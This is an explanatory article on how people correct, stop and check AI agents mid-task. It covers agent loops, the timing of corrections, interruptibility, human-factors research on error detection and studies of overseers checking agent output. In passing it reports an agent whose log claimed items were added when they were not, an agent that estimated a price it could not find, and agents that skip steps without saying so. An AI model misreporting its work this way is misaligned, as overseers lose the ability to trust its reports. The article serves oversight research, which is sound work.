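# Correcting AI Systems While They Work: Steering, Stopping, Undo, and Why Checking Is Harder Than Fixing

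## What happens when a person corrects an AI system partway through a task

An AI agent carries out a task in repeated steps, using tools such as search, files or email. It may work for minutes or hours, and in that time the person who assigned the task often realises that the request was incomplete or that the work is going wrong. Correcting means changing the work, or the instructions behind it, once someone knows or suspects that there is an error. This is harder with an agent than with an older chatbot, which answered a question and stopped, because the agent keeps editing files, booking things and writing to other people while the person decides what to do. How difficult a correction is therefore depends a good deal on when it arrives.

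### How an agent works

Agents run in a loop, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model assembles a text called the context, which contains the person's request, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model reads the context and produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for outside software to do something, such as open a page or send a message. The software carries out the call and adds the result to the end of the context, and the model reads the whole text again. The loop ends when the model writes an answer without calling a tool.

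Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives a small example in *How the agent loop works*. A person asks the model to fix some failing tests. The model runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports that they pass. A larger job can involve dozens of such tool calls in sequence.

Within a task, the model works only from its context, so a correction can influence its next choice only once it has been added to the end of that context. Codex normally leaves earlier text unchanged so that OpenAI can reuse computation it has already done, and even a change of settings arrives as a new message. A wrong instruction therefore stays in the context above its correction, along with every result based on it. When a long task nears the context's maximum size, the software replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude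 Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, warns that detailed instructions from early on may get lost, and an early correction presumably can too.

People can see and change different things at each step:

| Step of the loop | What a person can see | What a person can change |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads its context | Their own request and standing instructions; rarely the whole text | The request, the instructions, the list of permitted tools |
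| The model picks a tool call | The tool and the details of the call, sometimes a summary of the reasoning | Approve the call, alter it or block it |
| The software runs the tool | That the call is in progress | Cancel it |
| The result enters the context | The tool's output | Add a message for the model to read along with the result |

The table shows what is technically possible, and many products offer less. An agent's trace is the record of its steps, tool calls and stated reasoning. A developer can show users the whole trace, just one line per step, or only the final answer. Some of the reasoning can't be displayed, because the developer's software never gets it in readable form. Codex, for example, receives a readable summary of the reasoning and an encrypted portion that only OpenAI's servers can decode. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, argue that AI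 systems generally don't show users their intermediate steps, and that the steps may be baffling even when shown, since they can differ greatly from how a person would do the job. For coding agents, *From Watching to Steering* (2026) recommends building traces from observable actions instead of the agent's own account of them.

### One wrong date, four moments

A person can correct an agent before it starts work, while it is working, after it has ordered an action but before the action takes effect, or after the action has taken effect. Suppose an organiser asks an agent to arrange a dinner for a team of nine on Thursday the 12th, but the right date is Thursday the 19th.

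If the organiser spots the mistake before sending the request, the correction takes a couple of keystrokes and there is nothing to repair. Some products give people more time to catch mistakes before the agent acts on them. In Claude Code's plan mode, for example, the agent explores and proposes a plan without editing the person's source files, and the organiser could notice a wrong date then. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, users often interrupted just as the agent had finished its plan and was about to carry it out.

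Suppose instead that the agent has been running for ten minutes. It has checked nine calendars, found three restaurants with a table free on the 12th and noted who is vegetarian. The organiser then types "the 19th, not the 12th". The dietary notes are still useful, but the agent has to redo the calendar checks and table searches. No colleague has heard about the 12th yet, so the loss is mostly wasted work. However, the old results are still in the context, so the agent might now treat someone as free on the 19th because their calendar was clear on the 12th.

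A little later, the agent has booked a table and queued an email to all nine guests. The software has not sent the email yet, because it is waiting for the organiser's approval (a confirmation) or holding the message for half a minute (a delayed send). The correction is the same five words, but the organiser now also has to cancel the email, and with a delayed send has to do so before the half minute is up. The table booking is already past this point. Actions in the same task can be at different points in the sequence, so it can be too late to correct one but not another.

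Once the emails are out, typing the correction is the smallest part of the job. The agent has to cancel the table, which may mean losing a deposit, then search again, book again and write to nine people again. One guest has arranged a babysitter for the 12th, and another will read only the first email. The second email is a compensation, an action that makes up for an effect that nobody can exactly undo. Some actions are much easier to undo than others. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before changing it, but Anthropic notes that it can't do this for actions on remote systems such as databases.

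As people gain experience with an AI system, they seem to rely less on vetting each action beforehand and more on catching problems while the system works. Anthropic examined millions of interactions with its models, and according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often when something looks unusual.

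The dinner is invented, but Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured something close to it. They took 84 task descriptions with a needed piece of information missing, and had a simulated user supply that piece after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the actions that a fully informed agent would take. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of short tool-using tasks, the missing piece was sometimes the goal itself. The team counted how often at least one of three attempts succeeded:

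| When the agent received the goal | Success |
|---|---|
| From the start | 80% |
| After 10% of the run | 78% |
| After 30% | 50% |
| After 50% | 44% |
| After 70% | 39% |
| Never | 40% |

By 70 per cent of the way through the task, the information no longer helped. Agents also wasted more actions the later the message came. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of code repairs, the average number of actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken rose from 0.7 with the earliest message to 10.4 with the latest.

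Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a simple bound. Let *C(t)* be the share of the actions up to time *t* that depend on the missing piece. The value of supplying it at that time, *V(t)*, then satisfies

*V(t)* ≤ *V(0)* × (1 − *C(t)*).

When an agent is planning a dinner, a change of date quickly becomes harder to accommodate, because almost everything the agent does depends on the date. A guest's nut allergy affects only the choice of restaurant and menu, so the user can mention it later and leave the agent with less work to redo.

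The bound assumes that nobody can undo an action once the agent has committed to it, which is too pessimistic for some kinds of work. On the code repairs, learning the goal 90 per cent of the way through still raised success from 46 to 71 per cent, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code it has just written. The detailed results therefore don't support, as a general rule, the even more pessimistic claim in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than none. The samples are small (18 pairings of task and model for the goal figures on MCP-Atlas, 21 for the code repairs), and the models, which include GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the newest. The experiment also supplied missing information, whereas the organiser has to replace a false date, which probably leaves more work to undo.

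In a companion test, the same team gave three models requests with something missing and a way to ask the user questions, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. A request for dinner on the 12th looks complete, so an agent has even less reason to ask about it, and the organiser will usually have to notice the problem.

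### The parts of a correction

Every correction has six parts. The person notices that something is off, decides what is wrong and expresses it. The system receives the message and changes course. Finally, a person or the system repairs the effects of what the system did before the correction. A correction can fail at any of these points.

Noticing an error may require checking, which means examining work to find out whether it contains an error. This is a different job from fixing a known error. Deciding what is wrong is another separate step. The organiser may see an odd choice of restaurant and ask for a different one, without realising that everywhere better was full on the 12th. *From Watching to Steering* treats deciding what is wrong as its own stage, "understand", between observing an agent and intervening, and proposes traces that show which steps depended on which.

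It is easy to give an unclear correction. If a person says only "Not the 12th", the agent has to guess the new date. A bare refusal gives it even less information. Anthropic explains that when a person blocks a tool call, the model gets a rejection instead of a result and typically tries a different approach. Here, it might try another restaurant on the 12th.

The controls determine whether a correction reaches the system in time. In Claude Code, a typed correction waits until the running tool calls finish, while the Escape key cancels the running call at once. The model must then act on the correction. If the user changes a date, for example, the agent changes course only if the model gives the new date priority over the old one and drops the results that depended on the old date.

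Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. If an organiser presses stop after the invitations have gone out, nine guests still have the wrong date. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a principle of interruptibility, under which people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. The principle makes whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs responsible for halting the agent and, where necessary, reverting its effects.

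### From mixed initiative to intervenability

Designers wanted people to be able to stop and reverse software long before current AI agents existed. Cohoon (2026), a user-experience researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, links today's stop buttons and version control to Molich and Nielsen's 1990 usability rule that software should provide "clearly marked exits".

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) took up the harder case of software that acts on a guess about what the person wants. Researchers were then arguing over whether to build automated agents or better tools for direct control, and Horvitz wanted interfaces in which software and person could each take the initiative. The test system, LookOut, read an email, guessed the date and time of the meeting it mentioned and filled in a calendar appointment. The user could edit the appointment before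 saving it, so a wrong date was easy to fix. Several of the paper's twelve principles aim to make mistakes easy to correct: software should let people end a service easily, limit the harm from poor guesses, do less when unsure so that mistakes take less work to undo, and let people refine the result.

Horvitz also worked out when software should act without being told to. The argument compares four outcomes (the software acts or doesn't, the person wants the action or doesn't), and it boils down to this. Let *p* be the probability that the person wants the action, *B* the benefit of acting when they do, and *L* the loss from acting when they don't. Acting beats doing nothing when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, that is, when

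*p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*).

If *B* is 4 and *L* is 6, the software should hold off until it is 60 per cent sure. If easy correction lowers *L* to 1, 20 per cent is enough. So the easier it is for people to correct an agent, the more it should do unasked. Horvitz adds the option of asking the person, which is typically best when the probability is in a middle range.

Twenty years later, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, reduced 168 candidate recommendations to 18, eight of which correspond to Horvitz's principles. An early draft had a single guideline on efficient "invocation, correction, and dismissal". The team split it in three so that designers could tell whether a product met each one. Efficient dismissal means that people can easily ignore or get rid of a service they don't want, and efficient correction means that they can easily "edit, refine,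 or recover" when the system is wrong. Forty-nine practitioners then tried the guidelines out on 20 products, looking at features such as route planning, autocomplete and reminders, where a mistake is usually one bad suggestion or entry. There is much more to recover from when an agent has been sending emails for half an hour.

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) builds on Herrmann's 2017 work with Schmidt and proposes that designers plan for intervention from the start. An intervention is an exceptional, temporary change to an automated process, which then resumes. Asking a booking agent to move one dinner to the 19th is an example. Herrmann contrasts intervention with the emergency stop, citing truck drivers who switch off an unwanted braking assistant and sometimes forget to switch it on again. An intervention button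 would suspend the assistant for a set time. Herrmann also distinguishes intervention from reconfiguration, which changes the system permanently. Telling the booking agent never to book Thursdays would be a reconfiguration.

Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they require. Pausing a process is at the bottom, changing a single decision comes next, and at the top a person alters several connected processes and must foresee the side effects. The levels come from a psychological theory of how people plan actions, and Herrmann has not tested them. According to the chapter, no systematically designed, complete intervention interface exists yet, and laboratory studies are difficult because people intervene in response to rare problems that experimenters cannot reproduce on demand. Coding agents have made interventions easier to study, since collections such as *SWE-chat*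 record real interruptions and the steps that led to them.

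## Why people catch their own slips more easily than a machine's errors

The case for good correction tools rests partly on the claim that people fix their own errors more easily than they verify a machine's output. If this is right, an organiser who types the wrong date will probably notice without help and mainly need a quick way to change it, while one whose agent misreads the date will need more help noticing the error. Psychologists and engineers have collected evidence on this since the 1960s, mostly by studying people pressing keys, flying simulators or building spreadsheets. The evidence supports the claim for some kinds of error and goes against it for others.

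### Slips, planning errors and machine errors

In the dinner example, the organiser may have meant to type "19th" but typed "12th". Psychologists call this a slip, where a person intends the right action but does another. Or the organiser may have misremembered the date and typed what they meant to type. This is a planning error, where the action goes as intended but the intention or belief behind it is wrong. The organiser may also have typed "19th" and the agent got it wrong.

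The invitation looks the same in each case, but the organiser has different things to compare it with. After a slip, the organiser still has the 19th in mind, and a glance at the request is often enough to catch the error. After a planning error, the request matches what the organiser believes, so rereading it doesn't help, and they would need to check a calendar or ask a colleague. If the agent made the error, the organiser knows the right date but has to think of checking it, along with the restaurant, the guest list, the start time and whatever else the agent decided. The organiser never had an intention about some of these, so has nothing in mind to compare them with.

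Once people have detected an error, they still have to diagnose and repair it, and they can manage one step but fail at the next. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on how pilots and other operators notice failures, traces a version of these steps to work by Curry and Gai in 1976. It also describes a 1968 simulator study by Vreuls and colleagues in which autopilots failed during final approach. Some pilots misidentified which axis of the aircraft's movement had failed, and some disengaged the wrong axis or switched off the whole autopilot.

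When people catch their own slips, they detect the error, explain it and work out the fix almost in one step. An organiser who thinks "I typed the 12th and I meant the 19th" has done all three. An organiser who notices that an AI system has chosen an odd restaurant still has to explain the choice and work out any fix.

### What people know about their own actions

The clearest evidence of rapid self-correction comes from simple reaction tasks. Rabbitt (1966) had people make one quick choice after another, among four possible responses in one task and ten in two others. When people corrected an error, the correction came 100 to 150 milliseconds sooner than an equivalent correct response. The errors were early by the same margin. Plausibly, people sometimes responded before they had finished working out the answer, and had the right answer ready a moment later. They were slower on the first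 correct response after a correction, then returned to their usual speed.

Rabbitt and a colleague also studied what people do when a new signal arrives just after an error. Their responses were often wrong, but they weren't slow when the new signal called for the response they should have made the time before. They seem to have had that response prepared already. If dealing with the error had taken up all their attention, they should have been slow to respond to any signal.

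These are close to ideal conditions for self-correction, because each signal had one right response and people knew the rule. They could slip but could hardly have the wrong plan. To study errors in the messier conditions of everyday life, Sellen (1994), in *Detection of Everyday Errors*, used diaries to collect nearly 600 errors, including clumsy movements, lapses of memory and errors of judgement, and classified how people realised what they had done. Diaries are good evidence of how people notice their errors but poor evidence of how often they do, since nobody can write down an error they never noticed.

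Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, argues that people are aware of very few of the errors they make. They remember the ones they fixed, with some pride, but don't know how many are left. Panko, who has studied spreadsheet errors for decades, thinks this explains why spreadsheet developers are so confident in work that turns out to be full of mistakes. It is also a reason to be wary of the claim that we catch our own errors easily, because people would believe it whether or not it was true.

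Someone who has done a piece of work has some advantages over someone who checks it afterwards. They know what they intended, at least while it is fresh. They also get feedback as they work, such as when a formula returns an error message, or when they struggle to write a sentence because the argument behind it is muddled. And they remember the choices they made. An organiser who picked the second-best restaurant because the best one was full knows why it is on the invitation. A checker has to reconstruct all of this from the finished work or from a trace, if there is one.

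### Controlling a system and watching one

Aviation researchers have studied the related question of whether people notice a fault sooner while flying an aircraft or while watching an autopilot fly it. Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, started from the premise that to notice a fault, a person needs an idea of how the system normally behaves, which they call an internal model, and information about how it is behaving now. Someone at the controls should have a more precise model, because they know what they just did with the stick and can compare it with what happened. They can also feel their own hand movements. But flying takes up attention that could go into looking for faults, and a pilot who adjusts smoothly to a fault can remove the visible sign of it.

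In the experiment, five students in basic flight training either used a stick to keep a cursor on a moving target or watched an autopilot do it. Every so often the computer changed how the cursor responded to the controls, and the students had six seconds to notice and pull a trigger. They reacted much faster when they were steering. Wickens and Kessel describe them as only slightly less accurate when steering, on a measure that accounts for false alarms, but the raw detection rates show a bigger difference. When they had no additional task, all five students caught a larger share of the faults while watching, averaging 69 per cent compared with 48 per cent while steering.

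In the earlier experiment, the same students did both jobs, so they could use what they had learned from steering while watching. Kessel and Wickens therefore used separate groups in *The Internal Model*. One group steered for three days and then watched for three, another did the reverse, and another watched throughout. This time the people steering were both faster and more accurate than those watching, and the gap on a combined score was about five times as large as before.

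When the groups switched tasks, people who had steered first were better at watching than people who had started by watching. Three days of practice at watching gave the watch-only group no such improvement, and it gave people who then took over the stick at most a small advantage, which was gone by the next day. So doing a job by hand seems to teach people something about how it can go wrong that they don't learn from watching. The groups were small, though. The journal version, *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982), lists eighteen participants in total.

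It is less clear what exactly they learn. Wickens and Kessel at first attributed the advantage of steering to the feel of the stick, but Gawron reports that when they compared two sticks, people detected faults just as well with the one that didn't resist the hand as with the one that did.

Professional pilots have also shown the opposite pattern. In a 1977 study by Ephrath and Curry, which Gawron describes, fifteen of them landed a simulated aircraft with no visibility while the autopilot handled all, none or one axis of the flying. Pilots took longer to notice a failure on an axis they were flying by hand. They missed some of those failures, but none on an axis the autopilot was flying. According to Wickens and Kessel, Ephrath attributed a similar result largely to the extra workload of flying by hand. Wickens and Kessel contrast that result with an experiment by Young on a simpler task,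 in which people who were watching took two to five times as long to notice a fault as people in control.

Gawron calls this research sparse and contradictory, and favours an explanation that Rouse proposed in 1981. Controlling a system helps people notice faults if it gives them cues directly relevant to the fault and they have enough spare attention to use them. Otherwise, controlling the system only adds work. Following a cursor with a stick leaves some attention free, but landing an aircraft blind does not. Someone struggling to write a difficult report may likewise be too busy to notice an error that would be obvious to a colleague reading over their shoulder.

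A larger problem with using the tracking experiments to support the claim about people's own errors is that no participant had to detect one. The computer caused the fault whether the person was steering or watching. The results show that involvement in a task can make people better at noticing when something goes wrong with it, but they don't show whether people are good at noticing errors in their own judgement.

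### Complacency and being out of the loop

Many people who oversee machines have other work to do at the same time. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people detected an automated system's failures very efficiently when monitoring it was their only task, however reliable the automation was, but did worse when they had other work as well. The researchers present their results as the first experimental evidence that complacency (watching a machine less closely than one should because it usually works) affects performance.

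Gawron gives figures from a 1996 chapter by Parasuraman and other colleagues. Participants did a tracking task and a fuel-management task by hand while either looking after an engine display themselves or monitoring an automated system that did so. They detected 70 per cent of engine malfunctions when they looked after the display themselves and less than 40 per cent when they monitored the automated system. For pilots the figure was below 60 per cent. In another experiment, people caught a smaller share of the automation's failures when it was more reliable.

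This suggests that overseers will become worse at catching an AI agent's errors as the agent improves. But fewer errors may still get through, because the agent makes fewer to begin with. Suppose a person working by hand makes three errors in every hundred steps and catches 70 per cent of them, which leaves 0.9 errors. If a machine makes one error in every hundred steps and its overseer catches only 40 per cent, 0.6 errors remain. Those errors could still do more harm if they are stranger or more serious than the ones people make, which can't be determined from the error counts alone.

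Complacency overlaps with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing it against other information. Kerstholt and Passenier (2000), whose work Gawron also reviews, gave thirty maritime students one of two systems for diagnosing faults on a ship. One system required students to enter readings from the affected equipment before it gave any advice. The other did the whole diagnosis for them. Both systems gave the same advice, but students with the fully automatic one took more incorrect actions. When the experimenters removed the systems, the students who had entered readings also approached problems in a more structured way.

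Endsley and Kiris (1995) found something similar when they automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored knowledge. When the system failed, people took longer to make decisions, and the delays were associated with a poor understanding of the situation. How much understanding people lost depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause is that people shifted from actively working things out to passively taking in information. They call the difficulty of taking over after a failure the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

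Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist who studied the control of industrial processes, described the long-term version of this problem in a 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate as much of a job as they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator no longer practises the old skills but still has to step in when the automation can't handle a situation, which is likely to be when the job is hardest. The rest of the time, the operator has to watch the machine, which is exhausting. Bainbridge concluded that operators need more training than they did before automation, even though the machine does most of the work.

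Kessel and Wickens's results fit this argument quite well. Someone who wrote reports for ten years before handing the job to an agent is like the group that steered first. A new employee who has only ever checked an agent's reports is more like the group that watched from the start. Writing reports is very different from tracking a cursor, but if the same pattern holds, organisations may be relying on checking skills that their next generation of staff won't have.

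Failures are also harder to notice when nothing visibly changes. In the study by Vreuls and colleagues, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot went dead, but 5 of 216 in which it made the aircraft drift slowly off course. Without a warning light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to notice a dead autopilot and 7.2 seconds to notice a drift. They missed fewer failures with the light. An agent that skips a step without reporting it is a bit like the dead autopilot, because nothing on the screen changes to attract attention.

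### Errors that people miss in their own work

People also miss plenty of errors when no machine is involved. According to Panko, people who are writing, calculating or programming make errors in roughly 1 to 5 per cent of their actions. They are much worse at finding errors that are already there:

| Task | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Proofreading for simple spelling errors | 81% |
| Proofreading for more complex spelling errors | 66% |
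| Inspecting a spreadsheet | 60% |
| Inspecting program code alone | 20–40% |

The spreadsheet figure is an average over nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, and detection rates vary widely between types of error. In a 2004 study by Anderson, experienced developers looked for 14 errors in a spreadsheet. Fewer than 40 per cent of them found any given error in the harder half of the set, and for three errors the figure was below 10 per cent. More than 40 per cent missed even the simplest errors. Experience may not help much. Panko cites a 1993 experiment by Galletta and colleagues in which people with more spreadsheet experience finished checking sooner but found no more errors. This seems at odds with Kessel and Wickens's finding that practice at a task makes people better at monitoring it, although finding a wrong formula and sensing a sluggish cursor are very different skills.

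These figures are about checking in general. *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving* (Allwood and Montgomery, 1982) examined how well people catch their own errors. Ten people thought aloud while they solved two statistics problems, and another ten were told to check each step after they had done it. Together they made 56 errors and caught 25. About half of the errors they caught were computational, and they most often caught one by noticing that a calculation had produced an extreme value. An error that led to a believable number would have been much easier to miss. The instructions to check accounted for only nine of the corrections.

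In Panko (1996), in *Hitting the Wall*, people did even worse. Panko asked 72 business students to build a small spreadsheet that would price a wall in lava rock or brick. The task needed no specialist knowledge, and most of the students thought it was easy. All the same, 27 of the 72 spreadsheets (38 per cent) contained an error. The students had made only 30 errors between them, or 1.7 for every hundred cells in Panko's model solution, but a single wrong cell is enough to spoil the final price. If each cell has an independent chance *e* of being wrong, and the result depends on *n* cells, then the chance of at least one error is

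*P* = 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With *e* at 1.7 per cent and *n* at 25, the size of Panko's model solution, this comes to 35 per cent, which is close to the students' result.

Panko then taught most of the students how to check a spreadsheet and gave them back their own, without telling them whether it contained a mistake. Nineteen of these students had a faulty spreadsheet, and three of them fixed it. Twelve changed nothing, and one went from two errors to three.

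Seventeen of the 30 errors were omissions, and in eleven of those the student had overlooked that each crew had two people. The other thirteen were errors of logic, such as using the wrong method of calculation. Panko counted no mechanical errors, such as mistyped numbers, although some of the faulty formulas may have started out that way. None of the 864 cells that should have held plain numbers contained an uncorrected typing mistake. The students may have typed perfectly, but more likely they noticed and fixed their slips as they worked. The remaining errors came mostly from misunderstanding the job, and looking again with the same understanding didn't help.

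Panko had expected this because the frame of mind that causes an error may also prevent the person from seeing it later. Panko compares this to proofreading, saying that people find it harder to proofread their own typing than someone else's. Many writers would agree, since it is easy to read what one meant to write instead of what is on the page, but Panko gives no data for the proofreading claim.

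The spreadsheet results seem to show that people are better at checking other people's work than their own, but the comparison is unfair. In two experiments by Galletta and colleagues, accountants and business students missed about half of the errors planted in a spreadsheet, whereas 84 per cent of Panko's students failed to fix their own. Galletta's spreadsheets were well laid out, while those of Panko's students were often a mess. More importantly, Panko's students had already corrected the easy errors while building their spreadsheets, so they were likely to have a low success rate with the rest. The 16 per cent success rate measures how well people recheck finished work, and is little evidence of how many of their own errors they catch overall.

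Omissions are hard for anyone to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong. In a later paper, Panko writes that people rarely detect them, especially when they result from misreading the situation, citing Reason's 1990 book *Human Error* and a 1984 study by Woods. If an organiser forgets to mention a guest's nut allergy, neither the organiser nor the agent will find the mistake by rereading the request, though the guest would spot it at once.

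### A direct comparison

A proper test of the claim would have the same people look for the same errors while doing a task themselves and while a machine did it. *The Impact of Automation on Error Detection* (Fuld, Liu and Wickens, 1987) came close. Nine people did a decision-making task on a microcomputer, sometimes by hand and sometimes in an automatic mode, with identical errors to detect in each.

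The result went against the claim. People were better at telling errors from non-errors in the automatic mode than when they worked by hand. When working by hand, they were more reluctant to report an error (a conservative response bias) and rated their workload as higher. Similarly, someone checking their own draft may be tired from writing it and may need more convincing that it contains a mistake.

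The sample of nine people was small, and a task on a 1987 microcomputer has little in common with checking a report that a language model spent an hour writing. The errors were the same in both modes, so they presumably came from the experimenters rather than from the participants' own slips. If so, the participants lacked the main advantage of Rabbitt's participants, who could compare what they had just done with what they had meant to do. The experiment is therefore better evidence about involvement and workload than about slips, but it does show that doing the work themselves doesn't automatically make people better at spotting errors.

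### The claim by type of error

The claim is strongest for slips. In Rabbitt's experiments, people corrected their slips within a fraction of a second, and Panko's students left no typing mistakes among the plain numbers in their spreadsheets. An organiser who types "12th" but means "19th" has a good chance of noticing almost at once, as long as they can still see what they typed. This is also why it can be worth delaying an email for a few seconds after someone presses send.

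For errors of calculation, the claim is only partly true. People catch a fair number of their own, but seem to do so mainly when the answer looks odd. They can use the same cue to check a machine's figures if they know roughly what the answer should be. If an agent reports that dinner for nine will cost £9,000, most people will query it even if they haven't seen the calculation, but probably nobody will query £410 when the correct figure is £370.

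People have little or no advantage in finding their own omissions and planning errors, and may well be the worst people to look for them. The evidence for this is less direct, because it depends on comparing experiments that used different materials and on the reasonable argument that people check their work with the same beliefs they used to produce it. A second person adds different information, such as which day the dinner is. An AI agent could in principle do this too, for example by comparing the date in the request with the one in the organiser's calendar.

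How well people catch a machine's errors varies too much to sum up in one comparison. Ephrath and Curry's pilots never missed a failure on an axis that the autopilot was flying, while Parasuraman's participants missed more than 60 per cent of the engine malfunctions that the automation should have handled. People do better when monitoring is their only job, when the failure is easy to see and, according to Kessel and Wickens, when they have done the task by hand. Someone who glances between meetings at an agent's progress on a kind of task they have never done has none of these advantages. They are probably much more likely to notice their own typing mistakes than the agent's errors.

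## How well people check AI output, and what it costs

Most people who use AI systems know the output can be wrong, and most report checking it. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy per cent thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75 per cent described checking at least sometimes, including 13 per cent who said they always did, and 24 per cent described checking rarely or never.

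These are people's own accounts, and nobody counted the errors they caught. A quarter said they compared results with another source, usually through a search engine. Eleven per cent said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted something they knew, which leaves believable errors unchecked. Some had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the system. Others thought checking defeated the purpose: "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

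That last complaint is about how much time and attention checking takes. A change to a product can reduce both without changing the miss rate, which is the share of errors that get past the person checking.

Studies of medical paperwork show why it helps to measure both how well people check AI output and how long it takes. Some clinics use AI to listen to consultations and draft the notes. *For the record*, a review of this technology, reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. It also reports that human checking cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Checking can work well, though omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

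In everyday use, researchers usually know only how much people edited the AI's output. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports edits to 960 AI-drafted notes. Physicians changed a median of 9 per cent of the words and left 15 per cent of the notes untouched. One physician changed 1.9 per cent of the words on average and another changed 69.3 per cent. Physicians who changed little may have had good drafts or may have overlooked bad ones, and the editing data don't show which. The evidence on AI-drafted replies to patients is similar. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. In real-world pilots, clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts before sending them. Time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt their work was lighter.

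### Three studies of people checking an agent

To measure how often people miss errors, researchers need to know where the errors are. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which the researchers knew this. All three used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent browses the web while a person can see its plan, a written trace of its actions, screenshots and a final summary. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm with some experience of agents, so they were probably better at finding errors than most people.

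The team first watched people use the existing display. Participants ran three tasks at once: putting a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, listing every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and working out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, person and agent together got the pizza task wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipe task in five of ten and the aquarium task in ten of twelve.

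In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. In the one failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added when only two were in the cart. People found the trace long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer. One said, "I'm just gonna trust it," after seeing that the agent wasn't using the official website.

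The team then tested three shorter displays, made by hand from real runs of an agent using GPT-4o. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. A citation display gave a written answer with underlined phrases that people could click to see supporting screenshots. A specification display listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer, with ticks beside the requirements the agent had met. Participants, eight of whom had taken part before, imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the answer was correct. They could also say they had too little information to judge, which the researchers accepted as the right response on some tasks.

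| Display | Right verdicts on wrong answers | Right verdicts on all answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

The specification display had the lowest miss rate and the highest cost. However, each display was used with a different set of three tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

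The final study was a fairer comparison. It tested a new display, built around the specification, that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the trace and highlighted the evidence. A green tick meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant that it had left the requirement uncertain, and a red cross meant that it had found that the answer contradicted the requirement. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with a copy of the old one. The answers came from an agent using GPT-5, and half of them were wrong. People had about five minutes per answer, could search the web freely and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

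| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when missing a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The counts follow from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published. People caught the same number of wrong answers with either display. Accuracy rose slightly with the new display because people wrongly rejected two fewer correct answers.

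The increase in confidence may be the more serious problem. With the old display, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than a right one, so their doubt was a useful sign that they should look again. With the new display, they were about equally sure either way.

With only twelve participants, the study is too small to be conclusive. The difference in accuracy was 0.18 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94, which is consistent with anything from a moderate decline to a fairly large improvement. Confidence on missed errors rose by 0.85 standard deviations, with an interval that only just excludes zero.

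### Why people got faster and surer but not more accurate

The ticks came from the agent's own trace. If the trace wrongly recorded that the agent had met a requirement, the researchers still gave it a green tick because they were imitating a display that would have no access to the truth. A participant who relied on that tick was therefore relying on the agent's error. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the rows of green ticks raised people's confidence.

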